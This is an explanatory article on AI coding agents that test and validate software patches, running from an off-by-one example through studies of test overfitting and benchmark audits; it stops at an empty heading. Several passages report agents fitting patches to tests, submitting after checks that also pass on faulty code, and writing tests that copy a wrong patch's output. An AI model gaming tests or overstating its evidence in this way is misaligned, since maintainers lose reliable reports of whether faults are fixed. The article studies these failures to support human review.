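# AI agents that test and check software patches, and the role of human oversight

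## How a software fix is made, tested and released

Software maintenance means changing a program after it has been delivered. *Software maintenance*, a reference page from IEEE, the engineers' professional association, sorts this work into four types. Corrective maintenance removes faults found in use. Adaptive maintenance keeps a program running when its surroundings change, such as after an operating system upgrade. Perfective maintenance adds what users ask for, and preventive maintenance finds hidden faults before they cause a failure. IEEE estimates that maintenance accounts for 60 to 80 percent of a system's lifetime cost. IEEE Computer Society's *What is Software Maintenance?* gives the share more loosely, as commonly over half.

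Textbooks usually put the share of that money spent on repairing faults (corrective maintenance) at only 21 percent, against 50 percent for improvements (perfective maintenance). George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* warns that these figures come from studies of the early 1980s and probably no longer hold. The number of faults is a better argument for automation than the share of money spent on repairing them. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, by Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), quotes a developer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, who complained in 2005 that almost 300 bugs appeared every day, far more than the project's programmers could handle.

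A fix typically goes through nine stages: reporting, reproduction, fault location, patching, testing, review, merging, release and monitoring. Until recently, people did the thinking at every stage, with tools to help. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it submits a result. It can now do most of the work from reproduction through testing.

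### A page count that is off by one

Suppose an online shop splits its list of goods into pages, and requires that every item appears on some page and that no page is empty. A function in the shop's code, `page_count(items, size)`, calculates how many pages a list needs from the number of items and the number that fit on a page. It returns `items // size + 1`, where `//` divides and drops the remainder. For 12 items at 5 a page this gives 3, which is right. For 10 items it also gives 3, and the third page is blank. The function returns one page too many whenever the items fill their last page exactly.

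### From the report to a patch

The fault comes to light when a customer writes that ten products take up three pages. The report stage should turn an observation like this into a task with an owner. Traditionally, a user or tester wrote the report, and a developer decided how urgent it was and who should handle it. Much of this can be done without a language model. *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule-based bot at Meta, Facebook's parent company. When a test fails on code already merged into the company's main codebase, the bot files a task and attaches the error message and the stack trace (the list of function calls under way at the moment of failure). It then searches recent changes for the one that broke the test and uses the result to pick an owner. It also tries to screen out flaky tests, which sometimes fail even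 though the code hasn't changed.

Next, someone has to use the report to find an input and an environment in which the program reliably fails. The input is most useful as a reproduction test, which fails because of the reported fault and should pass once a patch has fixed it. For the shop, the test asserts that `page_count(10, 5)` equals 2, and it fails because the function returns 3. Developers used to write such tests by hand, if they wrote them at all, but agents can now write them. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of SWE-agent, an early research system that writes and runs its own reproduction code. Meta's agent is given a failing test at the start, so it only has to rebuild the environment in which the test fails.

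Locating the fault means narrowing a repeatable failure down to a short list of suspect lines. In `page_count`, only one line is suspect. In a large program, the developer would follow the stack trace and read outward from it. An agent does much the same with search commands. Seven of the 15 commands available to Meta's agent search for a file, a class, a method or a piece of text. The trace can mislead both people and agents. Xu, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* that the cause may lie in a global variable or other shared state, outside every function that the trace lists.

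Once a programmer or an agent knows where the fault is and has some idea of what the code should do, either can write a patch, a change to the program's code meant to fix the fault. For example, Patch A drops the extra page and returns `items // size`, while Patch B returns `(items + size - 1) // size`, which rounds the division up instead of down. A hurried person or a model could write either one. Models also have some trouble with the standard patch format, which refers to line numbers. Maddila and colleagues found that their models produced numbers for lines that did not exist, and they got better results from a search-and-replace format, in which the model gives the old text and the new.

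### Testing the two patches

The test stage runs a set of tests on the patched program and produces a verdict on each test, with a log. Test runs were automatic long before agents arrived. Large projects routinely use continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every proposed change. But people wrote the tests, read the failures and went back to the code. An agent can now read the failures and revise the code as well. On a benchmark of 123 real test failures at Meta, an agent got the broken tests to pass in 28.5 percent of cases without feedback from its checks. With the results of the tests and of static analysis (tools that examine code without running it), it did so in 42.3 percent of cases, after 11.8 rounds of feedback on average.

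The shop has one test from before the complaint, and it asserts that `page_count(12, 5)` is positive. This is a regression test, which checks that behaviour that should stay the same has not changed. It is a weak test because any page count from 1 upward passes.

| | `page_count(10, 5)` | `page_count(12, 5)` | Reproduction test (10 items give 2 pages) | Regression test (12 items give a positive number) |
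|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 2 | 3 | | |
| Faulty code | 3 | 3 | fails | passes |
| Patch A | 2 | 2 | passes | passes |
| Patch B | 2 | 3 | passes | passes |

Both patches pass both tests, so each is a plausible patch, meaning one that passes the tests it was given, whether or not it is correct. A correct patch does what the software is required to do, including in cases no test covers, and only Patch B does this. Patch A removes the blank page, but it gives 12 items only two pages, so the eleventh and twelfth products no longer appear in the shop. The faulty code had handled 12 items properly. A regression test that checked for exactly three pages with 12 items would have caught the error.

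The existing test is weak because of its test oracle, the source of the expected result that a test compares with the actual one. The reproduction test's oracle is the shop's requirement plus a little arithmetic, while the old regression test's oracle is only the expectation that a list with goods in it has some pages. Other oracles, according to Wu and colleagues, include a trusted reference version of the program and a human reviewer's judgment. A bad oracle can also make a test reject correct results. If a tester had taken the expected value from a run of the faulty code on 10 items, the test would have required 3 pages and failed both patches.

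### From review to monitoring

After the tests, the patch's author submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that is reviewed before anyone merges it. The reviewer has been a fellow developer or a maintainer, a person with the authority to accept changes to a project, who looks at the patch and its test results and then approves it, requests changes or rejects it. At Meta, an AI judge first checks the agent's patch. The judge is a language model that reads a patch and its evidence and accepts, rejects or ranks it, and it holds back patches that pass the test in a way Meta's engineers would find inappropriate. The other patches go to the engineer whose change broke the test, or to the author of the test. The recipient also gets a record of the agent's steps and the evidence that the checks passed, and may accept, modify or reject the patch.

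Merging adds the changes in an approved pull request to the main code, producing a new version. Software can do this automatically once a person has approved the request. Release then puts a snapshot of the main code on the servers or phones where people use it. Some fixes are released immediately as emergency patches to restore a service, and others wait for the next scheduled version. Release engineers have run this stage using tools that record which version of each component is in use where. Meta's repair agent stops before release, and its final output is a change for review. An agent that can run commands could in principle start a release too, so the limit depends more on the permissions its operators grant than on its skill.

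After release, monitoring tracks error counts, crash reports and complaints. If something is wrong, the result is a new report or a decision to roll back, which means restoring the earlier version. Engineers on duty have done this work with the help of automatic alarms, and an agent can take up a new failure as soon as an alarm has turned it into a task. A bad fix can still go unnoticed during monitoring, as Patch A shows. It causes no crash or error message, and the shop's pages look tidier than before, so only people who know that a product should be there can notice that it is missing.

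### From GenProg to coding agents

Attempts to automate the middle of this sequence are older than language models. In 2009 Weimer and colleagues presented a method, which they later called GenProg, that treats repair as a search. It starts with a faulty program, a failing test that shows the fault and several passing tests that represent behaviour to preserve. It then makes variants of the program by deleting statements, swapping them or inserting ones that resemble code elsewhere in the program, on the assumption that a check missing in one place is often present in another. Variants that pass more tests are more likely to be kept and combined. The search stops at the first variant that passes every test, and a final step removes unnecessary edits. GenProg repaired ten C programs, totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. The team's teaching example includes a patch similar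 to Patch A. Their function for the greatest common divisor printed the right answer for 0 and 55 and then ran forever. A variant that prints the second number and exits passes that failing test, but it gives 1029 for the pair 1071 and 1029, where the answer is 21. The passing tests are meant to eliminate such variants. In 2012 *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs, at $7.32 per successful run, counting any patch that passed all the tests as a repair.

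Facebook began testing automated patching on its Android app in August 2018, with a tool called SapFix. By September engineers had accepted some of its patches and put them into production, though the company still called the tool a proof of concept. According to Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz*, the tool could undo the change that had introduced a crash, apply a template drawn from engineers' past fixes or, failing that, make small edits to the statement that crashed. It checked that the result compiled, that the crash was gone and that no new crash had appeared, then sent the patch to an engineer, who had to approve it before it could be deployed. Language models allowed a far wider range of edits than templates and copied statements. SWE-bench, a set of tasks from real projects, gave researchers a common test in which a system receives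 the text of a reported issue and a snapshot of the code and has to produce a patch. Some systems, such as Agentless, locate the fault, repair it and validate the patch in a fixed order. A coding agent instead chooses each command based on the result of the last one. Xu and colleagues compared the two designs on 19 security flaws in Java programs. Claude Code, a general coding agent from Anthropic, fixed 16, while the best of the systems built specifically for patching fixed 13. They counted a flaw as fixed when the input that had crashed the program no longer did so and the project's functional tests passed. Meta's trial tracked whether engineers accepted the agent's fixes, which is closer to what matters to a maintainer. Over three months, engineers reviewed 80 percent of the fixes and merged 25.5 percent of all those the agent had generated.

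### Two questions for a pipeline

Whoever runs such a pipeline needs to know whether a patch is right and who may decide that it is. For `page_count`, checking whether the patch is right depends on a test that nobody had written, or on a reader who thinks to try 12 items. More testing will not settle who may decide. When the shop has no items, the faulty code returns one page and Patch B returns none. Patch B is right under the shop's requirement that no page be empty. But a shopkeeper might well prefer a single page telling customers that everything has sold out, which would make Patch B wrong. Someone needs the authority to decide which of the two the shop should show.

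## How agents reproduce a fault and write tests for it

An agent reproduces and fixes a fault in six steps. It builds an environment in which the program runs, writes a reproduction test from the bug report, runs the test on the old code, edits the code, reruns the test, and runs regression tests to check that the edit hasn't broken anything else. Agents often go back and repeat a step, and a mistake in an early step can make every later result meaningless.

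### From the environment to the regression tests

To build the environment, the agent installs the version of the program that the report describes, the libraries it needs and a tool that runs its tests. This setup can go wrong even when the correct fix is available. For *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) turned the repair tasks of SWE-bench into test-writing tasks. They dropped 311 of the 2,294 tasks because the developer's own fix produced errors or did not reliably pass the developer's own tests. The causes included intermittent failures of web requests, a test tool that blocked external programs, and slow tests that timed out. An agent in such an environment sees failures unrelated to its patch.

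The agent can take the input for the reproduction test from the customer's complaint about `page_count`. The complaint includes only the wrong result, so the agent has to work out the correct one from the shop's requirements.

The agent then runs the test on the old code, where it should fail. If it passes, the agent has probably misunderstood the report, or its environment differs from the customer's. A failure also needs checking, because a misspelt name or a missing library can make a test fail too. Mündler and colleagues saw SWE-agent submit tests with syntax errors and tests that passed on the faulty code. When they told it to run its tests before submitting them, without explaining how, it reproduced 18.5 percent of the 276 issues, up from 15.9 percent.

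After editing the code and rerunning the reproduction test, the agent has to choose regression tests. The SWT-Bench tasks come with about 120 existing tests on average, and the largest has over 4,800. The tests nearest the changed file take little computing time, but they miss damage to code elsewhere that calls the changed function. Some existing tests may also check for the faulty behaviour, and these should fail once it is fixed. The developers' fixes in SWT-Bench caused an average of 1.5 existing tests per task to fail. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* that a repair system can run the whole suite but has no information about which tests should still pass afterwards. When a test newly fails, the agent has to decide whether the patch or the test is wrong.

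### The fail-to-pass rule

Researchers judge reproduction tests by the fail-to-pass rule, under which a test must fail on the old code and pass on correctly fixed code. For a set of tests, Mündler and colleagues require that at least one goes from failing to passing and that none fails on the fixed code. According to *Otter* (2025), tests for TDD-Bench Verified, a benchmark of 449 Python tasks, should also cover the code change well, meaning that they run the changed lines.

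Benchmarks use the developer's historical fix as the correct one. An agent working on an open issue has no such fix. It can check that its test fails on the old code, but it has only its own patch to check that the test passes on fixed code. A pass then shows only that the patch and the test are consistent with each other.

The rule selects some useful tests for `page_count` and rejects another:

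| Test | Faulty code | Patch A | Patch B (correct) | Fail-to-pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 items give 2 pages | fails | passes | passes | yes |
| 12 items give 3 pages | passes | fails | passes | no |
| Both of these in one test | fails | fails | passes | yes |
| 12 items give a positive number | passes | passes | passes | no |

The test with 10 items separates the old code from the new, but not Patch A from Patch B. The test that requires 3 pages for 12 items separates the two patches, but a pipeline that kept only fail-to-pass tests would discard it because it doesn't separate the old code from the new. The combined test makes both distinctions, but an agent will write it only if it thinks of the 12-item case.

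A test can also satisfy the rule without checking for the fault. Suppose a patch moves the arithmetic into a new function called `round_up`, and the agent's test asserts only that `round_up(10, 5)` returns a number. The test fails on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, and it passes on any patch that adds the function, even if the arithmetic is wrong. The agent therefore has to find out why the test failed on the old code.

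### How many passing checks concern the fault

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, measured how often an agent's passing checks have anything to do with the reported fault. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 110 tasks from 64 code repositories, twice under each of three conditions, and obtained 643 of the 660 planned runs. Their software recorded all 3,730 commands the agent used to check its work after its first edit to the program. For each command, it separated the agent's test code from its changes to the program, then ran the same check on the faulty code, the agent's candidate patch at that point, and the developer's fix.

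Of the 3,730 checks, 797 had not given the agent a positive result. Another 15 gave a different result when repeated, and 370 did not run properly on the faulty code or the developer's fix, in some cases because they relied on something the agent had just added, as in the `round_up` example. That left 2,548 positive comparable checks, which had passed on the candidate and gave a usable result on the other two versions. The table sorts them by kind and gives an example of each, where Patch A is the agent's candidate and Patch B is the developer's fix.

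| Faulty code | Developer's fix | Checks | Example for `page_count` |
|---|---|---|---|
| fails | passes | 1,007 | 10 items give 2 pages |
| fails | fails | 370 | 12 items give 2 pages |
| passes | passes | 1,141 | 12 items give a positive number |
| passes | fails | 30 | 10 and 11 items give the same number of pages |

The 1,171 checks that passed on the faulty code make up 46.0 percent of the 2,548. They would have passed if the agent had changed nothing, so they cannot show that the fault is gone. They can still be useful. If the agent had written Patch B, its test for 12 items and 3 pages would be among them, and it is an excellent regression test. The problem arises when an agent has no other checks. In 23.8 percent of the baseline runs, where the agent worked without any added messages, it submitted a patch after seeing checks pass, and none of its positive comparable checks had failed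 on the faulty code.

The other two conditions were attempts to reduce this share. In the feedback condition, the software immediately reran each passing check on the faulty code and gave the agent the result. In the reminder condition, the agent received a message of similar structure and force, warning that a passing check may cover only part of the issue, but no result from the faulty code. The share of runs that ended with only non-discriminating evidence was 21.4 percent with the reminder and 13.6 percent with the feedback, a difference of 7.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). Before the experiment, Xu and Wu had set 10 points as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. The feedback therefore very probably helps more than the reminder, but the difference may be too small to matter. Compared with no message, the feedback reduced the share by 10.5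 points.

Better evidence did not lead to better patches. The share of results that passed the benchmarks' tests was 65.9 percent without messages, 66.0 percent with the reminder and 66.8 percent with the feedback, differences well within chance. Still, the feedback takes a median of only 11 seconds of replay per run, and someone deciding whether to believe an agent would want to know that its only passing test also passes on the faulty code.

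Two smaller trials on 20 of the tasks suggest that the figures depend heavily on the set-up. With GPT-5.6 Terra, a sister model, 40.5 percent of baseline runs ended without discriminating evidence, compared with 18.9 percent for Sol on the same tasks. The reminder alone cut Terra's share by 7.5 points, and adding the replay results had no detectable further effect. When Sol had to provide a plan first and go through a verification phase before submitting, its share was only 8.3 percent even without messages. Xu and Wu also note that their recording began at the first edit. It is good practice to run a failing test before editing, but such a test counts only if the agent ran it again later.

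### Using generated tests to filter patches

If an agent produces several candidate patches, it can run its generated tests on all of them and discard those that fail. In 2024 Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both fixes and tests, and kept a fix only if it passed all the tests. The share of kept patches that were correct (precision) more than doubled, to 47.8 percent, but the filter also discarded four out of five correct patches (a recall of 20 percent). They don't report the number of patches behind these percentages.

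The successors to the 2024 models have a similar problem. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 82,579 patches that coding agents had written for 619 tasks, on average about 45 correct and 89 wrong ones per task. They had 12 combinations of model and agent software write tests for each task, then ran these tests on the faulty code, the developer's fix and every collected patch. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests satisfied the fail-to-pass rule on 367 of the 619 tasks (59.29 percent). On 57 tasks (9.21 percent), they also accepted every correct patch and rejected every wrong one, and no other combination did better.

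This is a very strict standard, since one wrong verdict out of about 133 is enough to fail a task. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks on which every model in a trial group reproduced the fault. The averages are more informative for someone who wants to use the tests as a filter. Sol's tests rejected 88.57 percent of the wrong patches but accepted only 50.20 percent of the correct ones. Tests from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were more even, rejecting 74.12 percent of the wrong patches and accepting 76.47 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, if half of 100 patches were correct, Sol's tests would keep about 25 correct patches and at most 6 wrong ones, while the tests from Opus 4.8 would keep 38 correct patches and at most 13 wrong ones. Which is preferable depends on how many candidate patches there are. A pipeline with dozens of candidates for one fault can tolerate losing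 half the correct ones, but a pipeline with only one candidate has no fix left if the tests wrongly reject it.

One of Sol's short tests made both kinds of error. The web server Caddy has a setting, `default_bind`, for the network addresses on which it listens, and the server failed to start when a user listed more than one. Sol's test failed on the old code and passed on the developer's fix. However, it did not check the order of the addresses, as the official tests do, so it accepted a patch that had failed those tests. It also required an error message when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require, so it rejected a correct patch. Across all the patches for this task, the test rejected 66.2 percent of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1 percent of the correct ones.

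The issue doesn't mention the order of the addresses either, so Sol's test may have been right to ignore it. Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests, but developers' tests can also be too weak or too narrow. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), AI judges flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a curated part of SWE-bench, for tests that enforce details the task never states. Lu and colleagues screened their tasks for this problem, first with a language model and then by hand, but missed it in Caddy's task. Some of the measured errors are therefore disagreements about what the software should do.

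Training can make models better at writing tests. Lu and colleagues trained a small open model on test-writing examples, chosen by how well the resulting tests distinguished correct patches from wrong ones. The share of tasks on which the model's tests made no mistake rose from 1.29 to 3.88 percent. Its average repair rate on SWE-bench Verified also rose, from 67.53 to 71.84 percent. Part of the improvement comes from having more training data, since examples chosen by the fail-to-pass rule alone also helped, but less.

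### When one model writes both the patch and the test

A generated test is a weaker check on a patch if the same language model produced both. Ahmed and colleagues studied this on the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, using the same model in Agentless, which wrote the patches, and e-Otter++, which wrote the tests. E-Otter++ was a strong test generator for its time and produced fail-to-pass tests for 63.0 percent of these tasks, according to *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025). With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed the generated tests, but 50 of them (21.8 percent) then failed the benchmark's withheld tests. With GPT-4o, 58 of 176 (33.0 percent) failed them.

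The model then had up to 15 rounds to work on the patches that had failed. In each round it saw the test, the code and the logs, and revised either the patch or the test. With Claude, 22 more patches passed the generated tests, but 14 of them failed the withheld ones. This raised the total to 64 failures among the 251 patches that had passed the generated tests (25.5 percent). With GPT-4o the total rose to 71 among 198 (35.9 percent). When Claude could not see the test or the extra information and was told only whether the test had passed, 8 of the 14 patches that got through were still wrong.

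For example, the administration pages in Django, a toolkit for building websites, displayed data stored in JSON (a common text format for structured data) with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The generated test checked one small piece of data, which the revised patch converted correctly. But when data could not be converted, the patch displayed the placeholder for an empty field, while the withheld test required the data itself. The generated test gave the model no reason to consider that case.

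A patch can pass a good reproduction test and still break other behaviour. When Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the developers' own tests, 13 of the 223 Claude patches and 22 of the 194 GPT-4o patches that passed them broke other behaviour that regression tests covered. Both models are now old, so the percentages may well be different today. The study doesn't separate weak tests from weak patches, or compare these tests with another model's, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from using the same model for tests and patches.

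Using the same model for the patch and the test could hurt, though. If the model overlooks the shop's requirement that every item appear on some page, that mistake can lead it to write both Patch A and a test that checks only for blank pages, which Patch A passes.

Models write worse tests when they see a wrong patch first. A test needs an expected result, and the model may take it from the patch. When testing Patch A with 12 items, for example, a model can compute `12 // 5` and write that 12 items should give 2 pages. This test passes on the wrong patch and fails on the right one. The patch also influences the choice of inputs, because the model is more likely to think of the special cases the patch handles than the ones it misses. Xu and Wu cite an experiment by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in which tests that models wrote after seeing an incorrect implementation detected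 fewer faults than tests written independently. Xu and Wu's own data also include many tests that depend on the candidate patch. Of the 1,377 checks that failed on the faulty code and passed on the candidate, 370, or 26.9 percent, failed on the developer's fix.

A result from Mündler and colleagues seems to conflict with this. On 172 issues, showing GPT-4 a wrong patch and the files it changed raised the share of issues it reproduced from 8.1 to 10.5 percent, the same increase as showing it the correct patch and its files. But they measured whether the tests reproduced the reported fault, and a wrong patch can help with that by pointing to the right file. The test with 10 items reproduces the shop's fault, yet Patch A still passes it.

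The obvious precaution is to write the test from the report before any patch exists, in a session without access to later patches, and to change its expected results only if the requirements show they are wrong. Using a different company's model to write the tests may help less than hoped. Wu and colleagues warn that models with different names may share training sources and interpretations.

### Planting faults to test the tests

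Mutation testing finds gaps in a set of tests before a wrong patch exposes them. A tool makes a small, deliberate change to the program and runs the tests on the changed version, called a mutant. If at least one test fails, the tests can detect that kind of fault, but if they all pass, there is a gap.

Changing the 1 to a 2 in Patch B, which returns `(items + size - 1) // size`, creates a mutant that gives 2 pages for 10 items and 3 pages for 12. It therefore passes every test in the first table above, including the combined one that caught Patch A. But for 11 items it gives 2 pages where the shop needs 3, so the eleventh product disappears. A new test that requires 3 pages for 11 items fails on the mutant. This test runs only lines of code that the other tests already ran, so measuring line coverage would not have shown that it was missing.

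Some mutants behave exactly like the original, for instance when the tool writes `size + items` instead of `items + size`. No test can catch these equivalent mutants, and no program can identify all of them. People who use mutation testing have traditionally lost time on them.

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Meta used on seven of its products between October and December 2024. The system starts from a description of a problem that concerns engineers, in this case past privacy faults. A language model adds similar faults to the code, creating altered versions called mutants, and the system keeps those that build and pass all existing tests. A language model then judges which mutants are equivalent to the original code. For each of the rest, it tries to write a test that passes on the original and fails on the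 mutant.

From 10,795 classes (units of program code), the system generated 31,677 mutants, of which 9,095 built and passed the existing tests. It removed those it judged equivalent or could not judge, which left 4,660, and wrote 571 new tests. Of these, 277 covered no additional lines. In a sample of 381 mutants that researchers checked by hand, 93 were equivalent because they differed from the original only in a comment, sometimes one describing a bug that the model had not introduced. After the researchers stripped out such comments and removed identical copies, the system found 96 percent of the equivalent mutants, and 95 percent of those it discarded were equivalent.

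Engineers on WhatsApp and Messenger reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73 percent. Of the tests they rated, they considered only about 36 percent relevant to privacy. Acceptance ranged from 56 percent on WhatsApp to 90 percent on Messenger, and Foster and colleagues think the difference may reflect the habits of the two teams. The acceptance rates don't measure how many real faults the tests later caught.

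The method also assumes that the current code is correct. Applied to the faulty `page_count`, it could produce a test that requires 3 pages for 10 items, and the fixed code would then fail that test. The method is best suited to code that people already trust, where it guards against later changes in behavior.

Meta has since tried tests with the opposite purpose, which are meant to fail if a proposed change contains a fault. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated these tests before changes were merged. A failure can also mean that the test itself is faulty, so they used fixed rules and language models to filter out false alarms. They analysed 22,126 generated tests and reported 41 possible faults to engineers. The engineers confirmed 8, and 4 of these would have led to serious failures.

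## Why a patch that passes its tests can still be wrong

No set of tests can run a program on every possible input. The shop's `page_count` takes any number of items and any page size, but its two tests try only 10 items and 12 items at a single page size. A patch can pass both and still be wrong on other inputs. The one-line patch `return 2` ignores both the number of items and the page size, yet it passes because the first test requires 2 pages for 10 items and the second checks only that the result is positive. Researchers call this overfitting to the tests, a term from statistics, where a curve can run through every known data point and still predict new ones badly.

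### Searching until something fits

Few programmers would write `return 2`, because they know what the function is for. A repair program that tries thousands of small edits and stops at the first one to pass the tests lacks that knowledge. Each wrong edit is unlikely to pass, but among thousands a few probably will. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) cites an analysis of early repair tools in which most of the passing patches amounted to deleting functionality.

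Early evaluations hid the problem because researchers judged patches with the same tests that had guided the search. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues had the tools repair small programs using one set of tests, then judged the patches with an independent second set. On programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Patches did better on the second set when the first set was more thorough, but trimming each patch to its essential edits did not eliminate overfitting. Novice programmers overfitted too, and the tools did no worse than the novices.

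*An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined all the patches that two tools, SPR and Prophet, could generate. For 19 of 69 defects in eight open-source projects, these included a correct patch. For 11 of those 19, the first SPR patch to pass the tests was correct. According to Wu and colleagues, wrong patches that passed outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude across the defects in the Long and Rinard study. A tool that stopped at an early passing patch could find fewer correct repairs when it was allowed to try more kinds of edit, because it had more candidates to test and could reach a wrong patch that passed the tests before it reached a correct one.

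Coding agents start with a much better chance of finding a correct patch, since a language model can partly infer what the code should do. But an agent that edits and reruns the code until the tests pass is also searching for a patch that passes, and its operators may sample dozens of patches for one fault.

### What a pass is worth

The value of a pass depends on three quantities. Let *q* be the share of candidate patches that are correct, *s* the share of correct candidates that the tests accept, and *f* the share of wrong candidates that they accept. Correct patches that pass then make up *qs* of all candidates, and wrong patches that pass make up (1 − *q*)*f*. The chance that a passing patch is correct is the first group's share of the two together:

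*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*)

Suppose the tests accept 95 percent of correct patches and 25 percent of wrong ones. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 candidate patches from a strong agent and 1,000 from a weak one.

| | Strong agent (*q* = 0.5) | Weak agent (*q* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 500 | 200 |
| Correct candidates that pass | 475 | 190 |
| Wrong candidates | 500 | 800 |
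| Wrong candidates that pass | 125 | 200 |
| Chance that a passing patch is correct | 79% | 49% |

Passing the same tests means very different things in the two columns. A strong agent that moves from easy faults to hard ones shifts from the first column towards the second, even if the tests stay the same.

The odds that a passing patch is correct are *q*/(1 − *q*), which depends on the agent, times *s*/*f*, which depends on the tests. Here *s*/*f* is 3.8. The acceptance rates in SWEPatchTest give about 4.4 for tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol and about 3.0 for those written by Claude Opus 4.8. For 79 percent of the weak agent's passing patches to be correct, the tests would have to accept only about 6 percent of wrong patches instead of 25 percent.

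Repeated attempts increase the number of wrong patches an agent submits. Suppose the weak agent submits the first patch that passes, and its attempts are independent. With one attempt per fault, 19 percent of faults get a correct patch, 20 percent get a wrong one that passes, and the rest get no passing patch. With up to ten attempts, nearly every fault gets a passing patch, but the patch is correct for 48 percent of faults and wrong for 51 percent.

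Real attempts are not independent, and this probably makes a passing patch more likely to be wrong. An agent that reads the failure messages can shape a wrong patch to fit the tests, as happened in the trials by Ahmed and colleagues, and this raises *f*. Faults that take many attempts also tend to be hard ones, for which *q* is low. A patch that passes on the tenth attempt therefore deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first.

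Nobody running a live pipeline knows *q* or *f*, because measuring them requires someone to find out which passing patches are wrong.

### Re-examining patches that had passed

Wang and colleagues examined 877 patches that three repair systems had written for SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer edited along with the fix, so they first ran all the developers' tests. Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8 percent) failed at least one test that the developer's fix passed. One of these patches changed how Django encodes old-style session data, so the existing decoding function no longer worked with it.

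The PatchDiff tool looks for faults that no existing test covers. It gives a language model the agent's patch and the developer's fix, and asks the model to write tests that pass under one and fail under the other. It then runs each test 20 times on both versions to screen out flaky tests. PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches, and 215 of these had passed all the developers' tests.

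A difference isn't necessarily an error, so Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the wrong patches was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy wrongly identified some ordinary coordinates as imaginary and raised an error instead of creating the point, but only when the user had turned off automatic evaluation. The developer corrected the check, while the agent's patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also let users create points whose coordinates really were imaginary.

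Most of the undecided cases depend on requirements that nobody had written down. For example, in the plotting library Matplotlib, saving certain figures to a file caused an error. The agent's patch left out the figure's canvas, the object the library draws on, so the loaded figure had no canvas. The developer's fix kept the canvas available. The only request in the issue is to fix the error, and there is no mention of what a loaded figure should contain.

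Wang and colleagues estimate that 11 percent of all the passing patches were wrong. They assume that the rate of 22 in 77 holds for all 260 differing patches, which gives about 74, and add 23 that failed the wider tests without showing a difference in PatchDiff. But this estimate counts every undecided patch as acceptable. If all of them were wrong, it would rise to about 31 percent. Neither figure includes faults in the 594 patches that neither check flagged.

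The inspection also suggests that reviewers should look for extra changes. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference came from something the agent changed but the developer did not, and in only 4 it came from something the agent left out. Extra changes caused 8 of the 22 definite errors.

### Stronger tests for the same benchmark

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a larger audit, reports a higher figure. It covers 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025, again only patches that had passed. GPT-5 wrote additional tests in two stages. It first targeted lines of code related to the fix that no test had run. It then wrote deliberately faulty versions of the developer's fix that still passed, much like the mutants in mutation testing, and added tests to catch them.

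The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8 percent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, dropping it to fifth place. Most of the benefit came from simply writing more tests and from using the faulty versions. The model's initial tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 tasks. Running the missing lines raised this only to 198 tasks. A test can run a faulty line without checking what it produces. Adding the faulty versions raised the total to 251.

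It is less clear how many of the 2,184 rejected patches are wrong. GPT-5 saw the developer's fix when it wrote the tests, so some tests could require incidental details of that fix. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53, and revised or removed the offending checks. Excluding those 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2 percent of the patches.

Yu and colleagues' leading example is also debatable. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to an external program. The developer's fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not, so they fail if someone has entered the password as a number. The issue, as they summarise it, does not mention numbers. A maintainer might call this failure a bug or tell the user to put quotation marks around the password.

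Yu and colleagues also examined 100 of the rejected patches individually and judged that each contained an error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Only one was an off-by-one error like the shop's.

The two audits used different patches and different rules, so the gap between 11 and 20 percent is weak evidence of whether agents have improved or got worse. Yu and colleagues counted a patch as wrong when a new test rejected it, whereas Wang and colleagues did so only when a person was sure it was wrong. By either rule, a substantial number of wrong patches passed a benchmark that people had already filtered for quality.

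### What maintainers would merge

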